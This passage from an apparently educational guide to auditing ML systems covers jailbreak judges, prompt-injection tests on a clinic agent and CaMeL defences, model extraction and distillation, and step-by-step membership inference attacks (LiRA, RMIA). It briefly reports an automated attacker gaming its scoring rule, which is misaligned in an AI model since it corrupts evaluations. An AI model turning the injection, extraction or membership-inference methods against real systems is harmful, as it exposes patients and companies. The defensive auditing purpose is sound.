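The judges are more accurate on ordinary replies than these results suggest, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The finding still matters for an audit because the flagged replies determine the reported success rate.

Judges can also make a model look too safe. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three general-purpose language models used as judges recognised only 6% to 65% of harmful replies. Surrounding the same harmful text with harmless framing changed 57% to 100% of their verdicts. A specialised classifier caught 97% and mostly withstood the framing, but an attack that used its weights fooled it on 21 of 30 replies. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily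 on its instructions and the underlying model, so the audit report should identify both.

Automated attackers can exploit a bad scoring rule without anyone intending it. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

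### Reporting the budget and the harm

An auditor could report a test of the lesion company's agent like this. The figures are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Controls one referral letter; knows the agent's tools but not its hidden instructions |
| Budget | 40 scenarios with 500 attempts each, by two people and a search program over ten days |
| Success per attempt | 100 of 20,000, or 0.5% |
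| Success per target | 6 of 40 scenarios, or 15% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 30%) |
| Judging | A program checked every action; two people confirmed each success |
| Harm | In four scenarios the agent sent a fake patient's result to an outsider; in two it marked an email as read |

The successes came from only six scenarios, four of which would have leaked medical data, so a hospital would learn little from the 0.5% success rate alone.

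An auditor testing jailbreaks has to establish what the reply would let somebody do. SecurityWeek reports a dispute over outputs that a researcher presented as coming from a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, which is a good reason for auditors to keep full logs and have an independent expert assess the content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed in practice, which is a reasonable test of whether a model refuses but doesn't measure the danger to other people.

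### Limiting what an agent can do

The company can also design the agent so that a successful injection does little damage. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates the agent's plan from the untrusted text the agent reads (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to send a patient's result to the doctor named in a referral letter. A planning model receives this request but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the result, finds the doctor's address in the letter and sends the message. A second, quarantined model reads the letter and returns an address, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records where every value came from. Before sending anything, it checks a rule, such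 as "patient results may go only to addresses in the clinic's directory".

An instruction in the letter to delete the clinic's records has no effect, because the program has no deletion step and the letter can't add one. If the letter causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the rule blocks the message.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's prompt injections. The seven-point loss is small next to PIGuard's 35, although the two tests used different setups. Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL because its design made their attack impossible in most of their scenarios. They warn that such designs suit only some tasks. For example, an assistant can't plan in advance for "do whatever the emails in my inbox ask", because the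 plan depends on untrusted text.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents working together. An agent that searches a database may read an instruction hidden there and pass it to a coordinating agent in its answer. The extended design treats the text as untrusted at both points, so the instruction can't change either agent's plan.

### What can be proved about the outer layer

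Code review and formal proof work on CaMeL's interpreter because people wrote it and can specify what it must do. For the referral letter, the auditor might want to prove that

for every text *s* that the quarantined model could return, the system sends a result to *s* only if *s* is in the directory

The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, because it allows the model to return any text. A static analyser can support it by tracing untrusted values through the interpreter, as it would trace a user's input through a web server. The auditor can also replace the quarantined model with a few lines of code that always return the attacker's chosen text, then check whether any forbidden action follows. This tests the worst case without the need to find a working injection.

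The guarantee doesn't cover false information. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between injections that change an agent's task and injections that leave the task alone but corrupt the data. A malicious letter could make the quarantined model pick the wrong doctor from the directory, or summarise a cancer diagnosis as harmless. The interpreter would allow both, because neither breaks the rule. Jailbreaks also remain possible, since the design treats user requests as trusted. The planning model can also misinterpret an honest request.

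The rules may also be wrong. If the assistant can add new contacts to the clinic's directory from incoming email, an attacker can get an address approved and later ask for a patient's results. The interpreter would send the results to the attacker even though it enforced its rule correctly.

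## Testing whether a model can be copied or stolen

A competitor can copy the lesion company's classifier by asking only for answers the company sells. A strict rule can't prevent this, though it can stop the company's agent from emailing results to a stranger. The auditor therefore has to measure how good a copy those answers allow and how much it costs to make.

### Three grades of copy

A copy has equal accuracy if it is right as often as the original. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, including inputs the original gets wrong. Exact equivalence means both models give the same output for every possible input.

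Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, define accuracy and fidelity over a test set. With *f* for the original, *c* for the copy and *y* for the correct label,

accuracy of the copy = share of test inputs where *c*(*x*) = *y*

fidelity = share of test inputs where *c*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)

Suppose the original and the copy each sort 100 photographs using two labels. Each gets 90 right, and they both mislabel only one of the same photographs. They agree on the 81 that both get right and, because there are only two labels, on the one that both get wrong. They disagree on the other 18, so fidelity is 82%. If they had mislabeled the same ten photographs, their accuracy would be unchanged but fidelity would be 100%.

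A fidelity of 82% is no evidence of copying in this case, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of photographs. In practice, even unrelated classifiers agree more often, because some photographs are hard for all of them.

A lopsided test set can make a useless copy look good. If 90 of the 100 photographs are benign and the original model labels 90 photographs "benign", a copy that always answers "benign" is correct 90% of the time and agrees with the original 90% of the time. The auditor should use equal numbers of benign and malignant photographs, or report the two groups separately.

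Two models can be exactly equivalent, giving the same answer to every input, even if their weights differ. For example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU and halving the weight applied to its output changes the file but not the model's answers, since ReLU(2*z*)/2 = ReLU(*z*). A thief could use this to disguise a stolen file by changing its hash. Agreement on a test set, however large, can't prove that two models are equivalent, because they might differ on an input outside the set.

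### Running the extraction test

The auditor acts as the competitor, trains a copy on the labels and percentages the service returns, and compares it with the original on photographs that neither network was trained on. The auditor then repeats the test with more queries and plots the copy's fidelity against the number of queries.

How much a competitor learns from each query depends on the photograph it sends. The simplest approach is to send random images from public collections. A more careful competitor would train an early copy, find the photographs that the copy classifies with the least confidence and send those next, because they give more information about the original model's boundary between "benign" and "malignant".

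The following results are invented. The original is right on 90% of 1,000 test photographs, half of them malignant.

| Queries | Cost | Accuracy of the copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | 68% | 70% |
| 1,000 | €500 | 70% | 73% |
| 5,000 | €2,500 | 75% | 79% |
| 10,000 | €5,000 | 77% | 82% |
| 20,000 | €10,000 | 79% | 84% |

To pass, the classifier must be at least 15 percentage points more accurate than the best copy the competitor can make with 20,000 queries. The gap is 11 points (95% confidence interval about 8.6 to 13.4), so the classifier fails.

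The row with no queries is a control, a network the auditor trained only on public photographs and their published diagnoses. Comparing the copy with this control shows that €10,000 of queries accounted for only 11 points of the copy's 79% accuracy. If the control had scored 76%, the classifier would have failed the criterion before the competitor sent any queries, and no change to the company's interface could have prevented that.

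Oliynyk and colleagues analysed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with each other. Few of the papers stated a threat model, and some that did then ran experiments that didn't match it. The papers differ in several choices that an auditor also has to make:

- **Photographs.** Some attackers had images from the same source as the original's training data. Others had images of the same kind from elsewhere, unrelated images or only synthetic ones. An auditor who borrows the hospitals' own photographs will probably build a better copy than a competitor could.
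- **Answers.** Some services returned a label, some a full set of probabilities, and some a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer.
- **Starting point.** The copy may share the original's architecture or not. It may also start from a network that someone else trained on similar images, a choice that Oliynyk and colleagues say earlier work overlooked.
- **Budget and measures.** Query budgets differ by orders of magnitude, and many papers report accuracy or fidelity but not both.

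These choices make it easy to misread a comparison. After 5,000 queries, Raj and colleagues' copy of the gallbladder classifier was 13 points worse than the original, and the auditor's copy of the invented lesion classifier is 15 points worse. This doesn't show that the lesion classifier is harder to copy, because the tasks differ and Raj and colleagues' copy learned from labels alone, while the auditor's learned from percentages.

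### How linear algebra exposed part of a language model

Researchers have made nearly bit-for-bit copies of small ReLU networks. The slope of such a network's output changes only when a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can work out the neuron's weights by measuring where the slope changes and by how much.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why these attacks don't work on commercial language models. The attacks need to make small changes to the input to measure a slope, and tokens can't be changed that way. The models are also far larger, contain parts that the attacks can't handle and return numbers with limited precision. The lesion classifier has some of the same protection because it is deep and returns whole-number percentages, which hide small changes in slope.

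Carlini and colleagues went after the last layer instead. At that point a language model has turned the prompt into a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*, and *h* is called the hidden width. The layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, *W*, to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *Wg*

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096.

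Take a toy model with three tokens and a width of two, where the first logit equals the first internal number, the second logit equals the second, and the third is their sum. One prompt might give the logits (2, 1, 3) and another (0, 4, 4). Any further prompt must give a combination of these two lists. For example,

(5, −1, 4) = 2.5 × (2, 1, 3) − 0.875 × (0, 4, 4)

Each list of logits has three entries, but the lists all lie on a plane because only two numbers feed the layer. The number of independent lists is called the rank. Someone who knows nothing about the model can find its hidden width by collecting logits for many prompts and calculating the rank.

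Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of logits into independent directions and measures how much the data vary along each. The variation drops sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia 1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method came within one of the true width on five of six public models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

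The same decomposition recovers the last layer in a scrambled form, *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h*-by-*h* table. The logits can't reveal *G*, because

*Wg* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*g*)

For instance, doubling every weight in the layer and halving every number fed into it would leave all the logits unchanged. In mathematical terms, the method recovers the layer "up to a linear transformation".

Commercial services at the time returned log probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Together, these features gave users enough information to calculate the complete logits. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200, and the researchers estimated that extracting its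 whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment and helped confirm the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

These models are now of historical interest, and the last layer is a small part of any of them. In the LLaMA example, it holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Auditors should still check what a service's features reveal in combination, since neither the log probabilities nor the adjustments looked dangerous alone. The lesion classifier isn't exposed to this attack because it has only two logits, computed from 2,048 internal numbers, so the rank can never exceed two.

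### Distillation campaigns in 2026

Companies that copy commercial language models mostly want to match the originals' accuracy on valuable tasks such as programming. They use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of such attacks in February. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger attempt, according to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities*. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported activity they linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot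 AI spearheaded a campaign*.

| Disclosure | Accused | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 |
| Anthropic, June | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 56 |
| OpenAI, September | A core group linked to Moonshot AI | 16,000 in two days | 4,000 | 4 |

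The last column shows why limits on individual accounts miss these campaigns. One programmer could easily send 670 requests in a few weeks. The campaign disclosed in June averaged about 26 requests per account per day over 45 days, so a daily limit of 100 would have stopped few accounts unless the traffic was very uneven. Anthropic describes a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

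All these figures come from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Anthropic also has an interest in being believed, because it cites the campaigns as a reason for US limits on chip exports to the same competitors. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI said that the attempts had not necessarily succeeded and that it didn't know whether all the activity was related.

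China has rejected the allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributes the June accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety". Tian also says that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees, but this reply doesn't address the fake accounts.

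Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's work, including pirated books and articles copied from the web. That may weaken the companies' moral claim to their models' outputs, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place or whether auditors should test for future ones.

The number of requests a competitor sends to a model doesn't show how much the competitor's own model improved. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. Answering this would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar experiment, which started from one pretrained model and compared training on what users normally see,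 including summaries of the larger model's reasoning, with training on the exact reasoning. Training on the exact reasoning generally gave better results on cybersecurity tests. This is a good reason to keep the reasoning hidden, but the study didn't measure what any of the accused companies gained.

### How much the new defences achieve

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new defences cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The company restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, trained a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* stresses that Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform. The measurements can't show whether the distillers gave up or moved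 to another provider.

OpenAI's November figures come from automated attacks on its own models. The share of attacks that recovered reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The share that recovered reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

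Keeping an attack's success rate low protects better against distillation than against prompt injection. Someone who wants an agent to leak one medical record needs only one success, but a distiller needs many. At a success rate of 54%, collecting a million pieces of reasoning would take about 1.9 million requests. At 0.2%, it would take 500 million, which would be much more expensive and much easier to notice.

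The defences can also block honest customers' requests. Anthropic puts its classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At 0.1%, a service with 10 million honest requests a day would block 10,000 of them. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since late September, so a customer might pay for a request that the classifier blocked by mistake.

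None of these defences stops a company from buying records of legitimate customers' conversations and training a copy on them without ever contacting the service. Most of the defences protect hidden reasoning, but the lesion company needs to protect the answers it sells openly.

### Auditing query monitoring and output limits

The auditor can use the extraction curve to determine how quickly the lesion company's monitoring must detect copying. In the invented results, the copy reaches the 15-point limit after 5,000 queries, so an alarm after 15,000 would come too late. The audit criteria can, for example, require the company to stop a campaign of 20,000 queries before it has answered 5,000, while wrongly suspending no more than one honest clinic in 1,000.

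To test whether the company detects copying, the auditor runs the campaign from one account, then from 40 accounts with 500 queries each. A third run uses the same 40 accounts but spreads each account's 500 queries over three months, or about six a day, which is as many as a small clinic might send. In each run, the auditor records how many answers the service gives before an alarm is raised. A company that only counts queries per account will probably catch only the first run, so its monitoring also has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, matching schedules or photographs from the same public collection.

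The auditor then runs the monitoring on a month of real clinic traffic to count the false alarms. False alarms matter more for a medical service than for most others, because a suspended clinic may have a patient waiting. The auditor should also check what happens after a ban, because Anthropic found that when it banned one account in a reseller network, another replaced it.

Output limits reduce what the competitor learns from each query. The lesion company could round the percentages to the nearest ten or return only a label. The auditor repeats the extraction test under each setting and compares the curves. Suppose the copy trained on 20,000 labels alone is right 76% of the time, instead of 79%. The gap is 14 points, so the classifier still fails, and clinics lose the percentages that helped them decide which patients to see first. The gallbladder experiment, which used only labels, gives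 little reason to expect this defence to work better.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

If prevention fails, the company may want to prove that a competitor's product is a copy. It can look for evidence with a fingerprint, a set of inputs to which the original gives unusual answers that an independent model would be unlikely to share. The company sends these inputs to the suspected copy and counts how many answers match the original's.

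Suppose the lesion company finds 50 photographs that its classifier gets wrong, and independently trained classifiers make the same mistake on 10% of them. If a competitor's classifier shares 20 of the 50 mistakes, the probability of sharing at least that many by chance is about 1 in 42 million. The calculation assumes that mistakes on different photographs are independent, which is rarely true. Two honest companies that trained on the same mislabelled public photographs could share many mistakes.

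The auditor can run a fingerprint on several independently trained classifiers to measure how often it wrongly identifies a model as a copy. Running it on the copies from the extraction test, before deleting them, measures how often it detects real copies. The auditor should also retrain those copies a little on new photographs, as a competitor trying to hide the copying would, and run the fingerprint again.

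A watermark is a feature that the company deliberately adds to a model's outputs to help identify copies. The company might train the classifier to give chosen wrong answers to photographs with a secret pattern in one corner, in the hope that a copy will give the same answers. It might make a language model use certain words slightly more often, which a statistical test can detect in large amounts of the model's text, and possibly in the text of another model trained on it. Rewording the text before training can weaken this signal.

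A secret pattern that forces a wrong diagnosis is a backdoor, even if the company put it there for a good reason. Anyone who discovers the pattern can make the classifier miss a melanoma. A competitor is also unlikely to include the pattern in its queries, so a copy trained on the classifier's answers may never learn it. For a medical product, it is better to use mistakes the classifier already makes as the fingerprint.

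### Stealing the weight file

Someone who steals the model file gets the exact model, including its weights, and doesn't need to build a copy. Auditors test for weight theft with conventional security methods, such as access reviews and penetration tests.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the attacker that the protection should probably stop:

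| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The scale helps with scoping because the company has to name its attacker to use it. A competitor who would pay €10,000 for queries might also pay an employee for the file, so the lesion company should probably aim for level 3. A developer of leading language models has to consider levels 4 and 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers, but most of what the top two levels cover is outside the scope of those measures. OpenAI lists encrypted model files and tighter access controls among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches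 GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Neither company's statement is an independent finding that a model has reached a particular level.

The size of the file affects which defences work. A very large language model might take up a terabyte. If the company limits outgoing traffic from its servers to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy the file, which gives the security team time to notice. The lesion classifier's 25 million weights take up about 100 megabytes, and the same limit would delay the thief by less than two minutes, so the company has to control who can open the file.

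The auditor lists every backup of the weights and every person and program that can read them, and asks the reason for each. They can also place a decoy model file next to the real one, copy the decoy out and see whether anyone responds. They check where the company keeps its encryption keys. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk or backup, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server can usually read them.

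An intruder who can't read the model file may still learn about the model from the machine that runs it. Oliynyk and colleagues cite attacks that recover details of a model from a processor's electricity use, electromagnetic signals or timing. These attacks usually require access to the hardware or to another program on the same machine. If the lesion company rents a shared server, the auditor should ask the cloud provider who else uses it.

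## Testing whether training records can be identified

Every photograph in the lesion classifier's training data came with a biopsy result, so an employer could learn that a job applicant has had a biopsy by showing that the applicant's photograph was in that data. The employer wouldn't need to copy the classifier or steal its file. If the company trained a second model only on confirmed melanomas, to predict which ones would spread, showing that the applicant's photograph was in that model's training data would reveal a cancer diagnosis.

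In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can infer whether a record was in a model's training data from the model's answers alone. They tested models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using data that included hospital discharge records. The attack works because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on, usually by giving the correct answer with more confidence.

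### Two hypotheses about one photograph

The auditor has a photograph and its correct diagnosis, and must choose between two explanations of the classifier's answer:

- H₀: the company trained the classifier without this photograph.
- H₁: the company trained the classifier with it.

The true positive rate is the share of training photographs that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other photographs that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both.

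The simplest test labels a photograph a member of the training set if the network's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* on a network that classified 92% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the test was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Some images are so easy to classify that a good network has a low loss on them whether or not they were in its training set.

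A single confidence threshold can therefore rank two patients in the wrong order. Suppose the first has an ordinary mole, which the classifier labels "benign" with 99% confidence whether or not it trained on the photograph. The second has an unusual mole, which the classifier labels correctly with 90% confidence if it trained on the photograph and 30% if it didn't. If the classifier returns 99% for the first and 90% for the second, the simple test will treat the first patient's photograph as more likely to be in the training data, although only the second result is good evidence that the photograph was used.

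### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced, avoids this mistake by working out what to expect for each photograph separately. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes it as still the main benchmark for newer methods. An auditor would run it on the lesion classifier as follows:

1. Train a large number of shadow models, which imitate the real classifier, each on a random half of the available photographs. With 256 shadow models, about 128 will have trained on any given photograph and 128 will not.
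2. Show the photograph to every shadow model and record the probability *p* that each gives to the correct label.
3. Convert each probability to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve. With two classes, the score is the gap between the two logits.
4. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the photograph and another to the rest. Each curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
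5. Get the real classifier's score for the photograph and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Suppose the shadow models that trained on a photograph have a mean score of 4 and the others a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. These means correspond to probabilities of about 98% and 88%. The real classifier's score is 4.5, which is 0.5 above the first mean and 2.5 above the second, so the ratio is

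e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

A score of 4.5 is about 20 times as likely if the company trained on the photograph as if it didn't. If the bell curves are accurate, no other test based on this score can flag more training photographs at the same false positive rate.

The employer would see only "99%", which could mean any score from about 4.2 to 5.3, so the ratio could be anywhere from 11 to 98. Rounding the percentages makes the attack less precise but doesn't stop it.

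An auditor can use the same set of shadow models to test every photograph. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train each CIFAR model, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. They also improved the attack by querying the model with flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image.

An attacker who later learns of a new target would have to train more models on data that includes it. The offline version of LiRA avoids this by using only models trained without the photograph. In the example, it would estimate how often such a model scores 4.5 or higher, which is about 0.6% of the time. Carlini and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version's true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full version's.

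### Why average accuracy hides the harm

Many earlier studies judged an attack by its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members of the training set. Carlini and colleagues object that this measure can give two very different attacks the same score. An attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest is 50.05% accurate overall, and so is an attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Among 10,000 patients, however, the first attack reveals with certainty whether ten of them were in the training data, while the second can't do this for any of them.

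They recommend measuring the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate instead. Their results for four attacks show how much the choice matters:

| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members flagged at a 0.1% false positive rate, CIFAR-10 | The same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
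| An earlier attack aimed at unusual images | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The attack on unusual images has the lowest average accuracy because it makes no confident guesses about most images. It is still much more dangerous than the two attacks above it for the people it singles out.

The lesion classifier's pass criterion has a similar weakness. It allows an attack to flag up to 2% of patients while wrongly flagging 1% of non-patients. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the patients with certainty and guesses about the rest. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags that 1% and about 1% of the others, or just under 2% of all patients, so the classifier passes. Yet if the training data covers 1,000 patients, the attack identifies ten of them with certainty. The auditor should add a criterion at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Measuring such a low rate takes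 several thousand non-members, because 0.1% of 1,000 photographs is a single photograph.

### How many flags are right

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false flags when few of the candidates are members. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and suppose someone tries it on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data:

- It correctly flags 2% of the 1,000 members, or 20 people.
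- It wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,000 others, or 99 people.

In this case, 17% of the flags are right. If half of the 100,000 people had been members, the same attack would have flagged 1,000 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so 95% of its flags would have been right. A test on equal numbers of members and non-members can therefore make the attack look far more reliable than it would be in use.

By the same arithmetic, if 1% of job applicants are in the training data, a ratio of 20 for the photograph raises the probability that it shows one of them from 1% to about 17%. That is weak evidence, but an employer doesn't have to prove anything to reject an applicant. In the larger example, employers could reject 99 people who were never in the data along with the 20 who were.

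### Cheaper attacks

Training 256 copies of a large model may be too expensive. The robust membership inference attack (RMIA) can work with one or two reference models, which serve the same purpose as shadow models. It measures how much more probable the target record is under the real model than under the reference models, then does the same for many other records. It flags the target record if this increase is larger for it than for most of the others.

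*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, which introduced RMIA, compares it with LiRA on CIFAR-100 using a single reference model. RMIA had an AUC of 0.872 and LiRA 0.69. AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that LiRA matches RMIA when the attacker can train many shadow models.

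Quantile regression can identify likely training records without shadow models. The auditor collects photographs known not to be in the training data and records the classifier's confidence on each. The auditor then trains a second model to predict, from a photograph's appearance, the confidence that only, say, 1% of similar photographs outside the training data would exceed. If the classifier's confidence on a photograph is above this predicted limit, the auditor flags the photograph as a likely training record.

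An even simpler method sets one threshold for each class, using the classifier's confidence or a related score called modified entropy. It can adjust for melanomas being harder to classify than harmless moles, but not for differences between individual melanomas.

### Audit mode and attack mode

Published comparisons of these methods often give some attacks more information than others. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates two situations. In audit mode, the tester knows which records are members and uses this to choose the best threshold. In attack mode, the tester has only similar data from elsewhere and must estimate the threshold, usually with shadow models. Audit mode shows the worst a given method could do, while attack mode is closer to what an outsider could achieve.

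Chen and colleagues also choose the measure according to how much harm each mistake does. Average accuracy suits cases where missing a member is as harmful as a false alarm. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate suits medical records, where the danger is that somebody could confidently identify a patient. When missing a member is worse than a false alarm, they use the share of non-members that a test correctly rules out while missing only 0.1% of members. The lesion company would need this last measure if a hospital withdrew its permission and the company had to find every photograph from that hospital in an old model's training data.

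This table gives average accuracy for two of their image tests:

| Method | CIFAR-100, audit mode | CIFAR-100, attack mode | ImageNet-100, audit mode | ImageNet-100, attack mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.15% | 67.45% | 60.34% | 59.66% |
| RMIA | 75.26% | 74.25% | 60.56% | 60.30% |
| Modified entropy, by class | 81.97% | 80.25% | 63.04% | 56.14% |
| Quantile regression | 80.53% | 80.53% | 57.26% | 51.05% |

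LiRA's inventors used 64 to 256 shadow models, but Chen and colleagues trained only five, so LiRA's low scores in their comparison are weak evidence of how well the method works at full strength. The comparison is more useful to an auditor with a small budget.

Their advice on choosing a method is also more general than their results support. They recommend quantile regression for attack mode, but although it had the highest accuracy in four of the six settings they compared, it had the lowest on ImageNet-100. They recommend RMIA when false positives must be rare. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flagged 9.44% of members on CIFAR-100, slightly more than modified entropy's 8.92%, but none on CIFAR-10. An auditor should try several methods on the audited system and report the most successful.

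The clearest finding was that most attacks worked better the more a network overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples much better than new ones. The CIFAR-100 network in the table was an extreme case, with 99.98% accuracy on its training images and 62.34% on new ones. Giving 10% of the training images wrong labels raised the modified-entropy attack's accuracy from 81.97% to 87.49%, probably because a network can learn a wrong label only by memorising the image. Mislabelled biopsy results in a hospital's training data may therefore make it easier to identify whose records were used, as well as mislead the classifier.

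Attacks were less accurate against models built from a network that someone else had trained on other images. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a confidence threshold fell from 82.22% to 58.24%, and that of quantile regression fell from 81.06% to 72.56%. The lesion company would probably build its classifier this way, so an auditor who used only the confidence threshold might miss much of the leak.

Auditors also use membership inference to check machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence without retraining the whole model. Chen and colleagues compared two unlearning methods and found that the choice of attack could change which method looked better. A company that says it has removed a patient's photograph from a model should therefore say which attacks it used to check.

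### Better training and the most exposed patients

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by attacking overfitted models. They tested LiRA with 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10 networks trained in three ways. For the last column of the table, the attacker uses shadow models to estimate a stricter threshold, meant to give a false positive rate of 0.001%.

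| Training | Accuracy on new images | Members flagged at a 0.1% false positive rate | Share of flags that are right if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.63% | 10.27% | 95% |
| With more measures against overfitting | 94.09% | 2.72% | 67% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained network | 97.00% | 0.52% | 49% |

The measures against overfitting, which included random changes to the training images, improved privacy without reducing accuracy. They weakened the offline attack even more than the full attack. With these measures and no pretraining, the offline attack identified only 0.54% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about a fifth of the full attack's rate. The gap between the two attacks is therefore larger for better-trained models than it was in the original study.

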